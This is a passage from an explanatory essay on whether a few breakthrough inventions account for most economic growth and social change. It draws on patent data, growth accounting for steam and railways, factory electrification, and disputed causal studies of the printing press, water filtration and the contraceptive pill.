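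If the value of nine million patents followed the Pareto formula exactly, half of it would come from the top 1.1 million patents with an α of 1.5, from the top 141,000 with an α of 1.2, and from the top 4,400 with an α of 1.1. A few dozen patents would be enough only if α were very close to 1 or below it. Some estimates for financial returns are that low, so the premise that a handful of inventions supplies most of the value could be true. But it depends on the extreme end of the distribution, where the evidence is weakest.

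Breakthrough patents are also concentrated in large organisations. In the 2018 working paper, 40 patent owners, including General Electric, Westinghouse and Eastman Kodak, held about 36 percent of the breakthroughs, while the 45 owners with the most patents held 19 percent of all patents. These companies employed many inventors, so the figures don't show whether a few individuals were responsible for the breakthroughs.

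### Private returns and social value

Large social change depends on an invention's benefit to everyone, but royalties and profits measure only what its owner earned. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) estimated that from 1948 to 2001, US producers kept only a tiny fraction of the social returns from technological advances and most of the benefit went to consumers.

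Social value could be more or less concentrated than royalties and profits, because the fraction of an invention's value that its owner keeps varies. Suppose that one invention is worth $10 billion to society and its owner keeps 1 percent, while another is worth $1 billion and its owner keeps 20 percent. The second owner earns $200 million and the first only $100 million, although the first invention is worth ten times as much to society. Some patents may be profitable mainly because they keep competitors out.

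Technical importance isn't a good substitute for private value either. Kelly and colleagues compared patents of the same type, issued to the same firm in the same year. The estimated market value of a patent at the 90th percentile of importance was less than half a percent higher than that of a patent of median importance. Social benefits are even harder to measure. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), there is no agreed way to measure the social impact of innovation beyond economic returns and effects on jobs.

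Many inventions also have no patent. Moser (2012), in *Innovation without Patents*, studied more than 8,000 British and American innovations shown at world's fairs between 1851 and 1915. Of the British exhibits in 1851, 89 percent were not patented. According to her slides published by the National Academies, only 15.3 percent of US exhibits in 1876 were patented. High-quality exhibits were more likely to have patents, so patent records probably include a larger share of important inventions than of minor ones. But patenting rates also varied greatly by industry, so an important invention in an industry with few patents could easily be missing.

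Basic scientific discoveries are harder to find in these records. The breakthroughs that Kelly and colleagues identify include two patents for better ways of producing penicillin, but not Alexander Fleming's discovery that the mould killed bacteria. The germ theory of disease could not be patented and earned no royalties, so it would not appear in any of these datasets.

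## Does economic growth come from major inventions or from small improvements?

Studies of firms and industries suggest that most measured growth comes from improvements to things that already exist, but many of those improvements would have been impossible without an earlier breakthrough. Much of an important invention's value comes from later improvements, so its earnings don't show how much the original idea contributed.

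The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, named two kinds of invention in his 1990 book *The Lever of Riches*. As Nuvolari (2026) recounts in *Innovation as economic history*, macroinventions are radical new ideas without a clear precedent, and microinventions are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques". Mokyr thought that macroinventions usually come from lucky discoveries and that the prospect of profit does little to produce them. Microinventions build on one another, respond to market demand, and supply much of the steady rise in productivity.

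Mokyr's definition depends on how new an idea is, which is a poor guide to its economic value. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, give the example of the shipping container, which required only simple changes to ships and docks but brought one of the most significant productivity improvements in transport after the Second World War.

It can also be hard to tell a major invention from a small improvement. James Watt's steam engine, patented in 1769, is one of the most famous inventions in history, but it was an improvement on Thomas Newcomen's engine, which had been in use for more than fifty years.

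### How firms grow

*How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) uses changes in employment to infer where growth comes from, because no dataset lists everything that US firms sell. Its data cover nearly all private businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013.

They distinguish three sources of growth. A firm can improve its own product, as Boeing did when it followed the 747 with the 777. It can improve on another firm's product and take its customers, as Apple did to Nokia, which economists call creative destruction. Or it can add a new variety, a product that doesn't replace an existing one. (The examples are from Garcia-Macia and colleagues' 2017 slides.)

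In their model, a better product attracts more customers, and the firm hires more workers to make it. Each source of growth therefore has a different effect on employment:

- A firm that improves its own product usually grows a little, while firms that don't improve theirs slowly shrink.
- A firm that takes over a rival's product may double in size, while the rival shrinks sharply or closes.
- New varieties increase the number of products in the economy. Average firm size hardly changed over the period, so the model treats growth in total employment as a sign that the number of products was growing.

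Small changes in employment were common. In 2003–2013, firms that grew less than threefold over five years accounted for 36 percent of job creation, a larger share than creative destruction alone would produce.

Large firms also closed too often for creative destruction to be the only source of growth. The average large firm had about 16 times as many workers as the average small one. If that was because it made 16 products, it would close only if rivals took over all 16 in the same period, which would almost never happen. But about 6 percent of large firms closed each year, compared with about 8 percent of small ones. In the fitted model, most firms have only one product, and the larger ones are often large because that product is very good.

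The May 2018 revision of Garcia-Macia and colleagues' working paper divides the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) as follows:

| Source of TFP growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improving their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Creative destruction | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| New varieties | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

An earlier version put the share of growth from firms improving their own products at 77 percent for 2003–2013, and that figure still appears in NBER's *Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?* (2017).

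The share of TFP growth due to own-product improvements rose by almost 14 percentage points between the first decade and the last because the other two sources added less. Own-product improvements added about the same amount in both decades, 0.98 percentage points a year in the first and 0.96 in the last.

The table divides growth by which firm improved which product. This doesn't separate small improvements from major inventions, because a firm can radically redesign its own product. The model also assumes that improvements by a product's maker and by rivals raise its quality by the same average amount, which was 7.5 percent in 1983–1993. The split between own-product improvements and creative destruction therefore depends on how often each occurs. In a typical five-year period, the maker improved 69 percent of products and another firm improved the other 31 percent. If rivals usually make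 larger improvements, the table understates creative destruction's contribution to growth.

The model may instead overstate creative destruction. For 2003–2013, it predicts that firms growing less than threefold would account for 21 percent of job creation, but their actual share was 36 percent.

It is less clear which firms do most of the improving. Garcia-Macia and colleagues attribute most growth to firms at least five years old. *Innovative Growth Accounting* instead tracks how firms open, close and expand their plants. It attributes almost half of growth to firms up to five years old, about three times their share of employment, and only a tenth to large established firms. But it also finds that most growth comes from firms improving their own products.

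### Breakthroughs from other industries

Many improved products contain a breakthrough from another industry. Kline and Rosenberg describe how clothing manufacturers, reputedly slow to change, adopted inventions from electronics, laser technology and chemistry. Aircraft makers used new metals and synthetic materials from other industries, and electronics became a large part of the cost of making an airplane. Some of the most important advances in machine tools came from connecting them to computers.

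Suppose a clothing firm buys a laser cutter, wastes less cloth, lowers its prices and hires ten more people. In Garcia-Macia and colleagues' model, this would count as the firm improving its own product. The estimate does not separately measure the contribution of the physicists who made the laser possible. Attributing a large share of growth to firms improving their own products is therefore compatible with the finding that productivity tends to grow faster after years with more breakthrough patents.

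But much technical change is small. Kline and Rosenberg list examples that only a specialist would notice, such as a harder alloy, a cheaper material, a design that vibrates less, or a new order of operations in a steel plant. Following one product or process for decades helps show how much such changes matter.

### Oil refining and rayon

Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, traced the history of cracking, which splits the heavy molecules in crude oil into lighter ones usable as motor fuel. The first commercially successful process for making motor fuel this way began operating in 1913. Its inventor, William Burton, ran a refinery for Standard Oil of Indiana. Workers had to stop his equipment every day or so to clean it. Between 1920 and 1922, companies introduced four major processes that could run continuously.

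For the rest of the 1920s, refiners mostly improved their equipment and built larger plants. Enos judged that later improvements to each process were as significant as the original innovation by "almost any measure other than originality". His measures included lower costs, savings in resources and greater output. Taken literally, this means about half of the gains came from later improvements.

The French inventor Eugene Houdry made the next major advance. He spent his own fortune studying catalysts, which are substances that speed up chemical reactions. He first succeeded in making motor fuel from heavy oil with a catalyst in 1927, and his process came into commercial use in 1936. A group of rival companies then set out to develop a process that Houdry's patents did not cover. In 1942 they introduced fluid catalytic cracking, in which the catalyst is a powder that flows like a liquid.

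According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, fluid catalytic cracking was at first no more profitable than existing processes, so its profits in 1942 did not reflect its potential. It realised that potential through fifty years of improvements, none as brilliant as the original idea.

Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, studied thirty years of detailed cost records from Du Pont plants that made rayon, an artificial fibre. Technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the plants' productivity gains. All of these gains came after rayon was invented, although some of the new machinery may itself have been a considerable invention.

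Both studies concern technologies that succeeded. People rarely spend thirty years improving a process that has no future, so long histories of improvement probably come from unusually good original ideas. Such histories can show that improvements made a good invention much more valuable, but not that the same effort would have made a poor one succeed.

### Steam

Steam power is the best-known case of a breakthrough that was slow to affect the economy. Crafts (2004) estimated in *Steam as a general purpose technology* that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

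Crafts used growth accounting, a method that divides growth among its immediate sources. A new technology can raise output per worker because each worker has more of the new equipment, or because the equipment's services become cheaper to supply. For steam, the formula is roughly

contribution = s × k + w × a

where s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of steam equipment, k is the annual growth in steam equipment per worker, w is the weight of steam power in the economy's output, and a is the annual growth in the productivity of supplying steam power.

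Crafts estimated in the 2003 draft of *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year from 1800 to 1830. But stationary steam engines accounted for only 0.4 percent of national income, so this growth in horsepower added 0.004 × 3.9, or about 0.02 percentage points a year, to economic growth. From 1850 to 1870, their income share was 1.2 percent and horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year, which gives 0.06 points. Even a fast-growing technology adds little to national growth while it is a small part of the economy.

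Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, gives the published estimates for steam engines and railways together:

| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

The annual gains are small, but together they would raise output per worker by almost 30 percent over the 150 years, with nearly all of the increase coming after 1830.

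The delay had a simple cause. For decades, steam power was too expensive for most uses. Crafts's 2003 draft gives these figures for its use and cost:

| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Annual cost of one horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907–1910 | 9,659,000 | £4.00 |

The costs are in the prices of the time. The 1760 figure is for a Newcomen engine in a mine, while the others are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal.

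In 1830, more than sixty years after Watt's patent, water still supplied as much power as steam. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, adopted high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century. But textile mills couldn't use them economically until better boilers arrived in the 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why it saved fuel.

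Watt's steam engine looks more important than later improvements if you count the pounds of coal saved, but less important if you compare how many times more work each pound did. Newcomen's engines used about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine reduced this to 12.5 pounds, high-pressure engines in the mid-nineteenth century to 5 pounds, and very high-pressure engines in the early twentieth century to 2 pounds. Watt's engine therefore saved 17.5 pounds, while all the later improvements combined saved 10.5. But Watt's engine did only 2.4 times as much work per pound of coal as Newcomen's, and the best later engines did more than six times as much as Watt's.

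The historian Nick von Tunzelmann had earlier estimated that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower if Watt had never invented his engine (reported in Crafts 2002, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*). That estimate doesn't measure the engine's importance in 1870, after engineers had spent another seventy years developing steam power.

Productivity also grew slowly in the British economy as a whole during the Industrial Revolution. Crafts (2020) estimates that total factor productivity grew by 0.32 percent a year from 1770 to 1800, 0.38 percent from 1800 to 1830 and 0.64 percent from 1830 to 1860. He gives two reasons for the slow start. Much of the economy had hardly changed, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 percent of workers. The famous inventions also needed many small improvements to reach their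 potential.

British patents have a similar pattern. Crafts cites a study by Nuvolari and Tartari that ranked patents from 1702 to 1841 by quality. Half of the top 0.5 percent date from 1794 or earlier, while half of all patents date from after 1823. Many of the most important inventions therefore came well before the rise in productivity growth, and many lesser ones came shortly before or during it. One would expect this timing if growth depended on small improvements, but also if major inventions took decades to spread.

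### Railways

Railways affected the British economy much sooner than stationary steam engines did. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by 1855 the railways' capital stock equaled 30 percent of annual national output. Crafts estimated in a 2003 draft that steam added 0.20 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1830 and 1850, with railways contributing 0.16 of those points.

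The economic historian Robert Fogel asked a different question about American railways in 1964. He wanted to know how much it would have cost to move the same goods without them. His measure, the social saving, is

social saving = (cost per load by water − cost per load by rail) × number of loads sent by rail

Fogel calculated that the saving on freight from railways was at most 4.7 percent of US national product in 1890. He concluded that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century", as Crafts (2003) recounts in *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras*. Gary Hawke similarly calculated that railways in England and Wales saved £9.7 million in 1850, a little under 2 percent of British national output.

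The formula can overstate the benefit. Suppose a load costs £3 to send by canal and £2 by rail, and railways carry a million loads. The formula then gives a social saving of £1 million. But if the price were £3, people might send only 600,000 loads. The other 400,000 are worth sending at £2 but not at £3, so their senders gain less than £1 per load. If the average gain on those loads is 50 pence, the true benefit is £800,000.

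The formula can also understate the benefit. As Crafts explains, the saving equals the whole gain in national income only if the rest of the economy is perfectly competitive. The formula also leaves out wider effects, such as gains from businesses moving to better locations or serving larger markets. Hawke thought these effects were small in Britain because canals had already helped large industrial cities develop. They could have been larger in places without good canals.

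Economists also disagree about what investors would have done with their money without railways. Fogel assumes that they would have found something else that paid equally well, so he counts only the saving from cheaper transport. Growth accounting also counts the contribution of the railway capital, as if nobody would otherwise have invested that money. The choice matters greatly for Britain in 1830–1850, because capital accounts for 0.14 of the 0.16 points that Crafts attributes to railways in his draft. He suspects that many economists would expect the truth to lie between the two methods.

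Fogel's figure, even if accurate, measures only the advantage of railways over the best alternative. Canals were a good alternative for much freight, so losing railways would have cost the economy less than losing cheap transport altogether. An invention can be extremely useful and still have a small social saving if people could have used something nearly as good.

### Electricity

In the United States, electricity had its main effect on productivity in the 1920s, about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened. Crafts draws on a paper by the economic historian Paul David, who attributed the delay partly to the time it took to redesign factories.

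A typical steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove many machines through rotating shafts and belts. Managers had to put the machines near the shafts, even if workers then had to carry materials across the building. When factories first adopted electricity, many replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. Factories gained more by giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order workers used them and stop one machine without affecting the others.

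The new layout was partly an improvement in how managers organised work, and it could make a factory more productive even if the electric motors were no better than before. But it would have been difficult or impossible when a single engine drove the machines through a system of shafts.

Electric power stations also became much more efficient. Kline and Rosenberg write that total factor productivity grew faster in electricity generation than in almost any other industry in the twentieth century, although the industry had no sudden major change in its products or processes. It already had its breakthrough, and a long series of small changes made electricity cheaper.

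### How to divide the credit

The main argument against crediting growth to small improvements is that, without the breakthrough, there would be nothing to improve. No amount of work on shafts and belts would have produced an electric motor. This is true, but many breakthroughs are worth little until somebody improves them, so the same reasoning also supports crediting the improvements.

An example shows the difficulty. Suppose an invention alone adds 2 units to national output. The improvements alone add nothing, because there is nothing to apply them to. Together they add 10 units.

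Without the invention, the economy loses all 10 units of the gain, and without the improvements it loses 8. These losses add up to 18 units, although the whole gain was only 10. This means 100 percent of the gain depended on the invention and 80 percent depended on the improvements, but these percentages are not shares of a total.

To get shares that add up, one can introduce the two parts one at a time and give each credit for what it adds:

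| Order | Credit to the invention | Credit to the improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Invention first | 2 | 8 |
| Improvements first | 10 | 0 |
| Average of both orders | 6 | 4 |

The average is an example of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It gives the invention the 2 units it adds by itself, plus half of the 8 units that require both. This is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but there are others. A historian who follows events in order might credit 2 units to the invention and 8 to the improvements, because the invention came first. Someone deciding whether to fund the original research might care more about the 10 units that would be lost without it.

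The loss of 10 also depends on the assumption that nobody else would have made the invention or a good substitute. If engineers would otherwise have developed a different machine that, with its own improvements, added 7 units, the original invention made the economy only 3 units better off. The history of oil refining suggests that this possibility matters. Enos reports that Joseph Adams, Jesse Dubbs and Carleton Ellis each came up with quite similar ideas for continuous cracking in about 1909. If any one of them had never worked on the problem, refiners would probably still have had a continuous process in the 1920s.

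The premise that a few major inventions account for most economic growth is plausible if it means that most growth depends on them in some way, since a modern factory would be very different without electricity. It is much less plausible that they produced most of the growth by themselves. Steam and electricity both took decades of further work to have their largest effects, and most of the people who did that work are not famous.

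### What growth accounting can settle

Growth accounting is good for showing when a technology began to matter and how large a part of the economy it was. It gives strong evidence against the idea that Watt's engine quickly transformed the British economy. Better data could change the estimates, but 160,000 horsepower was probably too little to have a very large effect on national output in 1830. In the published version of his study, Crafts also considers it unlikely that unmeasured benefits to other industries would change his conclusions. The most important new textile machines, for example, were originally designed for other sources of power.

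Growth accounting can't show how the economy would have grown without steam, because that depends on what people would have invented and built instead. Crafts makes the same point about computers. Growth accounting can measure the part of growth that came through computer equipment, but it is much harder to determine how much faster the economy grew because of computers.

TFP growth is also not an exact measure of technical progress. Crafts explains in his review of the evidence that TFP can rise when workers move to more productive industries, even if nobody invents anything. One of the earliest growth-accounting studies attributed perhaps 90 percent of the growth in US output per worker over eight decades to TFP. Angus Maddison later studied several countries and separated out the effects of trade, larger markets and movement between industries. On Crafts's reading of Maddison's figures,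 technical progress could explain less than 30 percent of growth in output per worker on average.

But TFP can also understate technical progress. When a mill buys a new kind of spinning machine, growth accounting attributes part of the extra output to the owner's investment. If the machine had never been invented, the owner might have bought more of the old machines, each adding less output than the one before. Part of the growth attributed to investment may therefore depend on invention.

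New products also cause a problem because economists calculate real output by adjusting for price changes, and a product that did not exist last year has no earlier price to compare with. If people would have paid much more for it than they did, a standard price index can miss most of their gain. Crafts cites an estimate that mobile phones were worth $111 billion more to Americans in 1999 than they paid for them. Productivity figures may therefore leave out some of the largest effects of new inventions on people's lives.

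## Have single inventions changed how people live?

Some inventions have plainly changed people's lives, but it is much harder to show that any one of them caused most of a large social change. Researchers have tried to do so for the printing press, clean drinking water and the contraceptive pill by comparing places or people that got the invention early with similar ones that got it later. They looked at city growth, deaths, and women's marriages and careers, outcomes that productivity figures mostly miss. In all three cases, other researchers have disputed the largest estimates.

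### The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 European cities and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Economists have found no sign of printing's effect in national productivity or income. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) looked at city populations instead. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so cities usually grew by attracting migrants, mainly through success in trade.

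Dittmar compared cities that had a printing press by 1500 with cities of similar size, location and political institutions that did not. Over the next hundred years, the cities with presses grew by about 20 percentage points more. They had no clear growth advantage in the century before. If the presses caused the whole difference, they account for 18 percent of the growth of European cities between 1500 and 1600.

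Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway. Dittmar argues that luck played a large part in where they settled. The alloy for casting type was a trade secret that spread through Gutenberg's apprentices, and many early printers wandered from town to town looking for financing. In 1500, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press. But Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, point out that building mechanical clocks required much the same skills as running a press, and they find evidence that clocks encouraged towns to adopt printing. A press may therefore have been partly a sign that a town already had skilled metalworkers.

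Dittmar's answer to this problem is to use distance from Mainz as an instrument, which is something that affects whether a city gets a press but has no other effect on its growth. A city 2.7 times as far from Mainz as another was about 6 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500, and it grew about 3 percent less over the following century. If distance mattered only because of the press, then

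effect of a press = 0.03 / 0.06 = 0.5

on a logarithmic scale. The unrounded figures give 0.58, which means that a press made a city grow by 78 percentage points more. On this estimate, printing accounts for 68 percent of city growth.

The larger estimate is fragile. Its standard error is 0.29, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a tripling of the city's population. Dividing by 0.06 also makes any error about 17 times larger. If distance from Mainz reduced growth by 1 percent for some unrelated reason, the estimated effect of a press would be off by about 17 percentage points.

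Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, doubts that distance from Mainz mattered much by 1500, because more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries already had printing presses by 1480. Zhao also simulated outcomes that depended entirely on distance from one randomly chosen place, then tested whether they appeared to depend on distance from a different one. They did in 94 percent of trials, at the usual level of statistical significance. Neighbouring places tend to be alike in many ways, so distance from almost anywhere can appear to matter.

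Dittmar had run some checks of this kind. He found no significant effect of printing when he used distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and no significant link between distance from Mainz and city growth before Gutenberg. The second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the estimated link between distance and growth was a little larger in the century before printing (0.05) than in the century after the first presses (0.03). The earlier estimate fell short of significance only because it was less precise. The simple comparison between similar cities doesn't depend on Mainz, so Zhao's criticism doesn't affect the 18 percent figure, but the original doubt about why those cities had presses remains.

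That figure also assumes that cities with presses did not grow at the expense of others. Dittmar offers some evidence for this, but cities then grew through migration, so a merchant who moved to a town with a press might otherwise have moved to one without.

Nearly all the extra growth was in ports. Among other cities, those with presses grew only about 10 percent more than those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated advantage among ports is so large (roughly a fourfold difference in population after a century) that the exact figure is hard to believe, especially as only 16 ports in that comparison had presses. But ports could plausibly have gained more, because printers sold hundreds of different arithmetic textbooks and merchants' manuals. These taught readers to convert currencies, calculate interest and keep accounts, skills that were most valuable to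 people in long-distance trade. Dittmar and Seabold later found that cities grew more where printers produced more material for business education.

The same presses also printed religious pamphlets. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant, although he too relied on distance from Mainz. Religious wars then emptied many German cities that had adopted printing early. Without adjustment for other differences, cities with early presses grew 20 percentage points more than other cities from 1500 to 1600, but only 7 points more from 1500 to 1800.

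The Reformation in turn changed what printers sold. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran found in *Language, Knowledge and Growth* that the share of titles in everyday languages rather than Latin rose from around 30 percent in 1500 to almost 60 percent in 1600. Many more people could then use printing, though the technology itself had hardly changed.

### Clean water

In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, Cutler and Miller (2005) studied 13 big American cities where total mortality fell by 30 percent and infant mortality by 62 percent between 1900 and 1936. The cities began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years, so Cutler and Miller could compare changes in a city that had just begun with changes in cities that had not. They concluded that clean water caused 43 percent of the fall in total mortality and 74 percent of the fall in infant mortality.

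These figures came down in several steps, beginning with an arithmetical mistake. Cutler and Miller had estimated that clean water lowered the natural logarithm of the death rate by 0.13, and they divided this by the 30 percent fall in deaths to get 43 percent. But a change in a logarithm is not quite a percentage. As Cutler and Miller explain in an *Erratum*, the right calculation is

share = (1 − e^(−0.13)) / 0.30 = 41 percent

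The correction is small for total mortality but reduces the share for infants from 74 to 59 percent, because the gap between log changes and percentage changes widens as the change gets bigger.

*Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2018) covers 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. Cities often introduced several health measures within a few years of each other, so the paper accounts for filtration, chlorination, sewage treatment, aqueducts and clean-milk rules together when estimating the effect of each. Filtration cut deaths from typhoid, which spreads through dirty water, by nearly 40 percent. Its effect on all deaths was only 1 to 3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. In the published version, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2022), filtration reduced infant mortality by 11 to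 12 percent, and none of the other measures seems to have contributed.

Much of the disagreement about infants came from copying errors. Anderson and colleagues found that 79 of the 410 counts of infant deaths in the 2005 study were wrong. Correcting only these counts reduced the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality from 35 percent to 12 percent. Cutler and Miller accepted the correction.

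They did not accept the much lower figure for total mortality, which depends partly on estimates of each city's population between censuses. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used official death rates, which the Census Bureau had calculated by assuming that each city kept adding people at the pace of the previous decade. Detroit grew much faster than that as its car factories expanded. The Bureau's method gave it about 600,000 people in 1917, while a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives more than 800,000. Detroit's death rate that year was 1,894 per 100,000 people using the first estimate, but only 1,405 using the second.

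Anderson, Charles and Rees's 2019 reply to Cutler and Miller follows the estimate as they change one thing after another:

| Change to the analysis (each added to those above) | Estimated fall in total mortality from filtration |
|---|---|
| Cutler and Miller's preferred estimate | 13% |
| A more standard statistical model | 10% |
| Allowing for sewage, milk and other water projects | 8% |
| Population from a straight line between censuses | 7.5% |
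| Corrected dates, then more years and more cities | 2–4% |

The figures in the last row would account for only 8 to 14 percent of the fall in mortality in the original 13 cities. Cutler and Miller (2020), in their *Comment* on the re-examination, still put the share at 38 percent. They had telephoned waterworks to check when filtration began, and they think some of the dates in the re-examination are wrong. Philadelphia, for instance, opened its filters in stages from 1902 to 1909. Anderson and colleagues dated the change to 1906, although the plant that supplied most of the city's drinking water opened only in 1909. Cutler and Miller also tried all 8,192 combinations of the two sets of dates, and every result fell within the margin of error of their own estimate. But that margin is wide enough to include the result of about 8 percent that they get with Anderson and colleagues' population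 figures.

Anderson and colleagues have the better case on population. The 1920 census showed that some of the Bureau's projections were badly wrong, and there is little reason to keep using a projection once there is a later count. The dates are harder to judge. Filtration certainly prevented many deaths from typhoid, but it probably did not cause most of the decline in urban mortality, and Anderson and colleagues admit that the causes of that decline remain "only dimly understood".

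Clean water may also have needed sewers to have its full effect. Anderson and colleagues describe a study by Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin of 60 Massachusetts municipalities between 1880 and 1920. It found that clean water and sewers together explained about a third of the fall in deaths among children under five and nearly half of the fall among infants. Almost all the cities in the later dispute already had sewers, so those estimates can't show their combined effect.

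Cities could also get clean water without filters. Chicago had no filtration plant until 1947, yet its death rate fell by 60 percent between 1850 and 1925. The city dug tunnels to draw water from farther out in Lake Michigan and reversed the flow of its river to carry sewage away from the lake.

### The contraceptive pill

US regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. Married women quickly started using it, but in many states a doctor could not legally prescribe it to an unmarried woman under 21 without a parent's consent. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, states lowered the age of adulthood or allowed minors to consent to their own medical care. They did so in different years, so a woman in one state might have access at 18 while a woman in another had to wait until 21.

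In *The Power of the Pill* (2002), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz used these differences to study women who graduated from college. They concluded that access to the pill led women to marry later and made it easier for them to enter long professional courses. A woman could begin years of training without either avoiding sex or risking a pregnancy that would end her studies. As more women postponed marriage, those who waited also had more potential husbands to choose from. The timing fits, since women's share of first-year law students rose from 10 percent in 1970 to 36 percent in 1980.

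In *More Power to the Pill* (2006), Martha Bailey found that women with legal access to the pill before age 21 were less likely to have a first child before 22 and more likely to do paid work later in their twenties. Between 1970 and 1990, the share of women aged 16 to 30 who were in the labour force rose by about 20 percentage points. Bailey attributed about 3 of those points to early access to the pill.

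Abortion law was changing in the same years. A few states made abortion widely available around 1970, and the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 1973. In *The Power of Abortion Policy*, Caitlin Myers (2017) re-examined the history of the laws on the pill and abortion and estimated their effects together. She found little evidence that access to the pill affected when young women married or had children, but access to abortion reduced the number of teenage mothers by about a third and teenage brides by about a fifth.

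Myers's results undermine the main explanation for the pill's effect on careers, which is that it let women postpone having a family. They don't show that the pill had little effect on society, and Myers herself thinks it contributed to the sexual revolution. All three studies measure only what happened when young, single women gained access a few years sooner. Most married women could already get the pill before states changed their rules for minors, so comparing those rules doesn't show how the pill changed married women's lives.

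### What a fair test requires

As with steam and electricity, how much changed in each of these cases depended on both the invention and what people did with it. The pill had been on sale for about a decade before many single women could legally get it. Chlorination was cheap and simple, but people in many towns disliked the taste and smell, and as late as 1939 only a third of American waterworks used chlorine. Filtration required cities to spend very large sums on public works. A press could print bookkeeping manuals or religious propaganda, and customers had considerable influence over which it printed.

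A fair test therefore requires comparing places that were alike before the invention arrived and knowing why some got it first. It must also account for other changes at the time, as Myers did with abortion and Anderson and colleagues did with milk and sewage, and check whether a gain in one place was offset by a loss elsewhere.

Even a study that does all this measures only the effect of having the invention sooner than other people, and can't show what would have happened if nobody had invented it. Dittmar mentions that people in Avignon and Haarlem were trying to develop printing at about the same time as Gutenberg. If Gutenberg had failed, Europe might well have had printed books a few decades later, and the social change due to his breakthrough would be the effect of having printing those decades earlier. But comparing cities with and without presses understates what Europe as a whole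 gained from printing, because cities without presses could still buy some printed books.

The choice of cases also creates bias. Researchers study the printing press because it is famous, and it is famous partly because so much changed after it appeared. Suppose 100 inventions each raise a city's growth by 5 percentage points, while unrelated events such as wars and good harvests raise or lower it by amounts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. If historians write about only the ten inventions followed by the fastest growth, growth after those ten would average about 40 points above normal, and the inventions would seem to have had about eight times their real effect. A good comparison group can remove much of this error for any one invention, but the sample would still leave out inventions that people expected to change the world and that did not.

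The American campaign against tuberculosis had a far smaller measured effect than its reputation suggests. Anderson, Charles and colleagues (2017), in *Was The First Public Health Campaign Successful?*, found that requiring doctors to report cases was associated with 6 percent fewer deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs, and opening a state sanatorium with almost 4 percent fewer. The campaign's measures together explain at most a small part of the decline in these deaths between 1900 and 1917.

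Conversely, some important inventions may be missing because everyone adopted them at once, which leaves no comparison group and makes even a large effect very hard to estimate. To find out how often single inventions change society, researchers would need to choose a set of inventions before knowing how they turned out and follow all of them, including the failures. The patent studies come closest to this, but they measure money, citations and the wording of later patents, not how people lived.

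## Do breakthroughs depend on exceptional people?

Gutenberg had rivals in Avignon and Haarlem, and three people had similar ideas for continuous oil cracking around 1909. If most breakthroughs have a second discoverer soon after the first, few of them depend on any particular person. They could still depend on exceptional ability, because the second discoverer may also be exceptional. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus, so its invention didn't depend on either one, though it may have required someone of similar ability.

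The evidence suggests that other people would have made many famous discoveries if the original discoverers had not, though sometimes much later. But it also suggests that people of unusual ability make far more than their share of discoveries.

### Would someone else have made the discovery?

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on a single inventor. "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" they asked. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men had each been called the exclusive inventor of the steamboat,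 and at least six claimed to be the first to run a railway on electricity.

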